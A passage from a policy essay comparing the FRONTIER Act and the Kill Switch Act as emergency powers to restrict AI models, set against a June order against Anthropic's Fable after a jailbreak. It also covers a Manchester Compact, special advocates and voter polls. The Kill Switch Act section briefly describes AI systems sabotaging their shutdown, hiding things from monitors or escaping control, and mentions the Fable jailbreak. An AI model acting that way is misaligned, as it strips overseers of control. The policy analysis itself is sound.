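|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What must be true | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident has already occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown |
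| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first; a full written finding for a final order | A report to Congress |
| First review | A hearing inside Commerce, with a decision within 30 days | A petition to the same Secretary within 48 hours; silence after five days counts as a refusal |
| Courts | Only after a final order, apart from constitutional claims | The D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days |
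| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; renewal needs a new finding | None |

The FRONTIER Act would have helped Anthropic most through its definition of a catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that a danger involving help with a weapon meets the definition only if the model's help is "not otherwise publicly available". If a Chinese model that anyone can download finds the same flaws, Fable's help was publicly available. Commerce could have replied that the same jailbreak might unlock far more than Amazon had tried. But at a hearing, it would have had to show Anthropic all the information it relied on and carry the burden of proof.

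The time limits would have helped much less. If Lutnick had issued a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had applied for a hearing that day, Commerce would have had until 12 July to decide. The real order ended on 30 June, so the whole episode could have taken place during the provisional stage, when courts can hear only constitutional claims and the Secretary doesn't have to publish the order. Congressional committees would at least have received a copy within three days.

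The bill also makes section 8 the only means by which anyone in the government, "including the President", may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from using export law instead, but perhaps only if they give catastrophe as their reason. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a later Secretary could do the same. A court might look past the stated reason, since the clause covers actions that rest substantially on catastrophic risk. It would be safer for Congress to state in the bill whether the clause applies in such cases.

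The FRONTIER Act would still let the Secretary restrict use by "categories of persons", which could mean all foreigners. The Secretary would have to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent the danger, which might help a hospital in Lyon that had lost access. But only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted, so if the hospital used Anthropic's models, it would depend on Anthropic to make its case.

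The Kill Switch Act would not have given Homeland Security the power to act in June. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, argues that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos, and presents the bill as a solution. But the bill's emergency power covers only incidents outside structured testing in which the system itself interferes with a shutdown, hides something from a monitor, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A researcher who tricks Fable into revealing software flaws would not trigger it. The bill also leaves export law alone, so Commerce could have sent exactly the same letter.

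The great advantage of requiring an actual incident is that the government must act on conduct instead of prediction, but officials may have to wait for people to die. The bill partly avoids this problem for systems that ignore their operators, because sabotaging a shutdown counts as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, but it doesn't avoid it for misuse by human attackers.

The 48-hour and five-day deadlines resemble those in aviation law. When the FAA suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review the emergency finding, and the board must answer within five days. But under the Kill Switch Act, the company petitions the Secretary who issued the order. Both bills would be considerably stronger if they copied aviation law's independent review. This would hardly slow the government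 down, because the FAA's suspension normally stays in force while the board decides.

### Closing the side doors

The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts. It accepts that a president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants disclosure and court access for every restriction, along with a possible congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". That phrase would have mattered most in June, because it would have covered a letter under export law whatever danger the letter cited. But the override would probably have come too late, since the House committee did not question Kessler until July.

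The think tank also gives an example of why treating like cases alike matters. Under a secret framework, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The think tank offers no evidence that anyone has considered doing this, but without published criteria, the Democrats couldn't show that they qualified.

### The Manchester Compact

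On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

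Burnham didn't specify who would decide which actors are bad. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and each could agree to that phrase while applying it to the other two. The independent experts would check developers, but the announcement doesn't mention anyone who would check a government that restricts a model. Lutnick could have signed such a compact in May, sent his letter in June and cited the fourth guardrail to justify it.

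The compact could still become useful if the negotiators add detail. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Fable partway through an evaluation. If recognised testing institutes had been promised continued access during a dispute, officials, Anthropic and the allies would have had an assessment from outside Washington. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

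### "One reaps what one sows"

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had brought this about and that "one reaps what one sows," according to Just Security. On this view, Anthropic can't complain about who imposed the restrictions because it had spent years asking for restrictions on dangerous models.

LeCun has a point about cause, because a company that tells officials its product resembles a weapon gives them a reason to treat it as one. The company should expect some of those officials to be hasty or hostile. Anyone who designs an emergency power should consider how the politician they like least might use it.

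As an argument about legitimacy, though, the objection fails. Somebody who asks for a police force has not agreed to arrest without charge. Amodei had asked for a power that depended on outside assessment and came with protections against arbitrary use, and the June order had neither. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" but still called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The objection also applies only to Anthropic, since Legion's developers and the nurse in Toronto had never asked for such a power.

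### Reasons that would help an attacker

The second objection is that openness is dangerous. If Commerce had published a full account of the jailbreak on 12 June, thousands of people could have tried it that evening.

That is a good reason to keep the details from the public but a poor one for keeping them from Anthropic, which needed them to repair the flaw. A judge could also have heard both sides in a closed courtroom. Security researchers customarily report a flaw to the maker privately and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. Commerce could likewise have published most of its reasons at little risk once Anthropic had repaired Fable's safeguards.

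Secrecy is harder to manage when the accused must not see the evidence, for example because it would expose an informant. Britain introduced special advocates for such cases in 1997. These security-cleared lawyers read the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person in a closed hearing. After seeing the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission, so it is hard for them to discover an innocent explanation that only the accused would know. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights therefore held that a detained suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

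In Megaspeed's case, a special advocate could have tested whether Commerce had evidence that chips were diverted or only suspected it. The advocate might not have known that a strange shipment had an ordinary explanation, but would have been the first person outside the government to ask about it. Special advocates would do little for someone excluded by a rule that covers all foreigners, because there is no secret file about her to challenge.

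### Whom the public trusts

Americans don't seem eager to leave these decisions to the president or to the companies. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 15 and 16 September, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Only 19% approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Even among Republicans, only 40% approved and 42% were not sure. Asked for their own priority in AI, 76% of voters chose safety and 12% innovation, but only 13% thought Trump put safety first. The survey took place three months after his administration had taken a model off the market, citing security, so either few people had noticed or few believed the reason.

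Navigator Research, a polling project close to the Democrats, found in October that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that people worry much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity.

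The public shares the government's fear of bad actors but would rather have someone else set the rules. This is encouraging for proposals with an outside assessor, though people may trust "independent experts" less once specific experts are named. People can also support a power without agreeing on who should hold it. Rep. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to be able to shut their systems down, but that doesn't settle who should order a shutdown.

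A majority can also approve of treating other people unfairly. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution that people believe has the right to rule and one that actually has it. These polls measure only belief, and only among Americans, so they exclude the nurse in Toronto and the hospital in Lyon.
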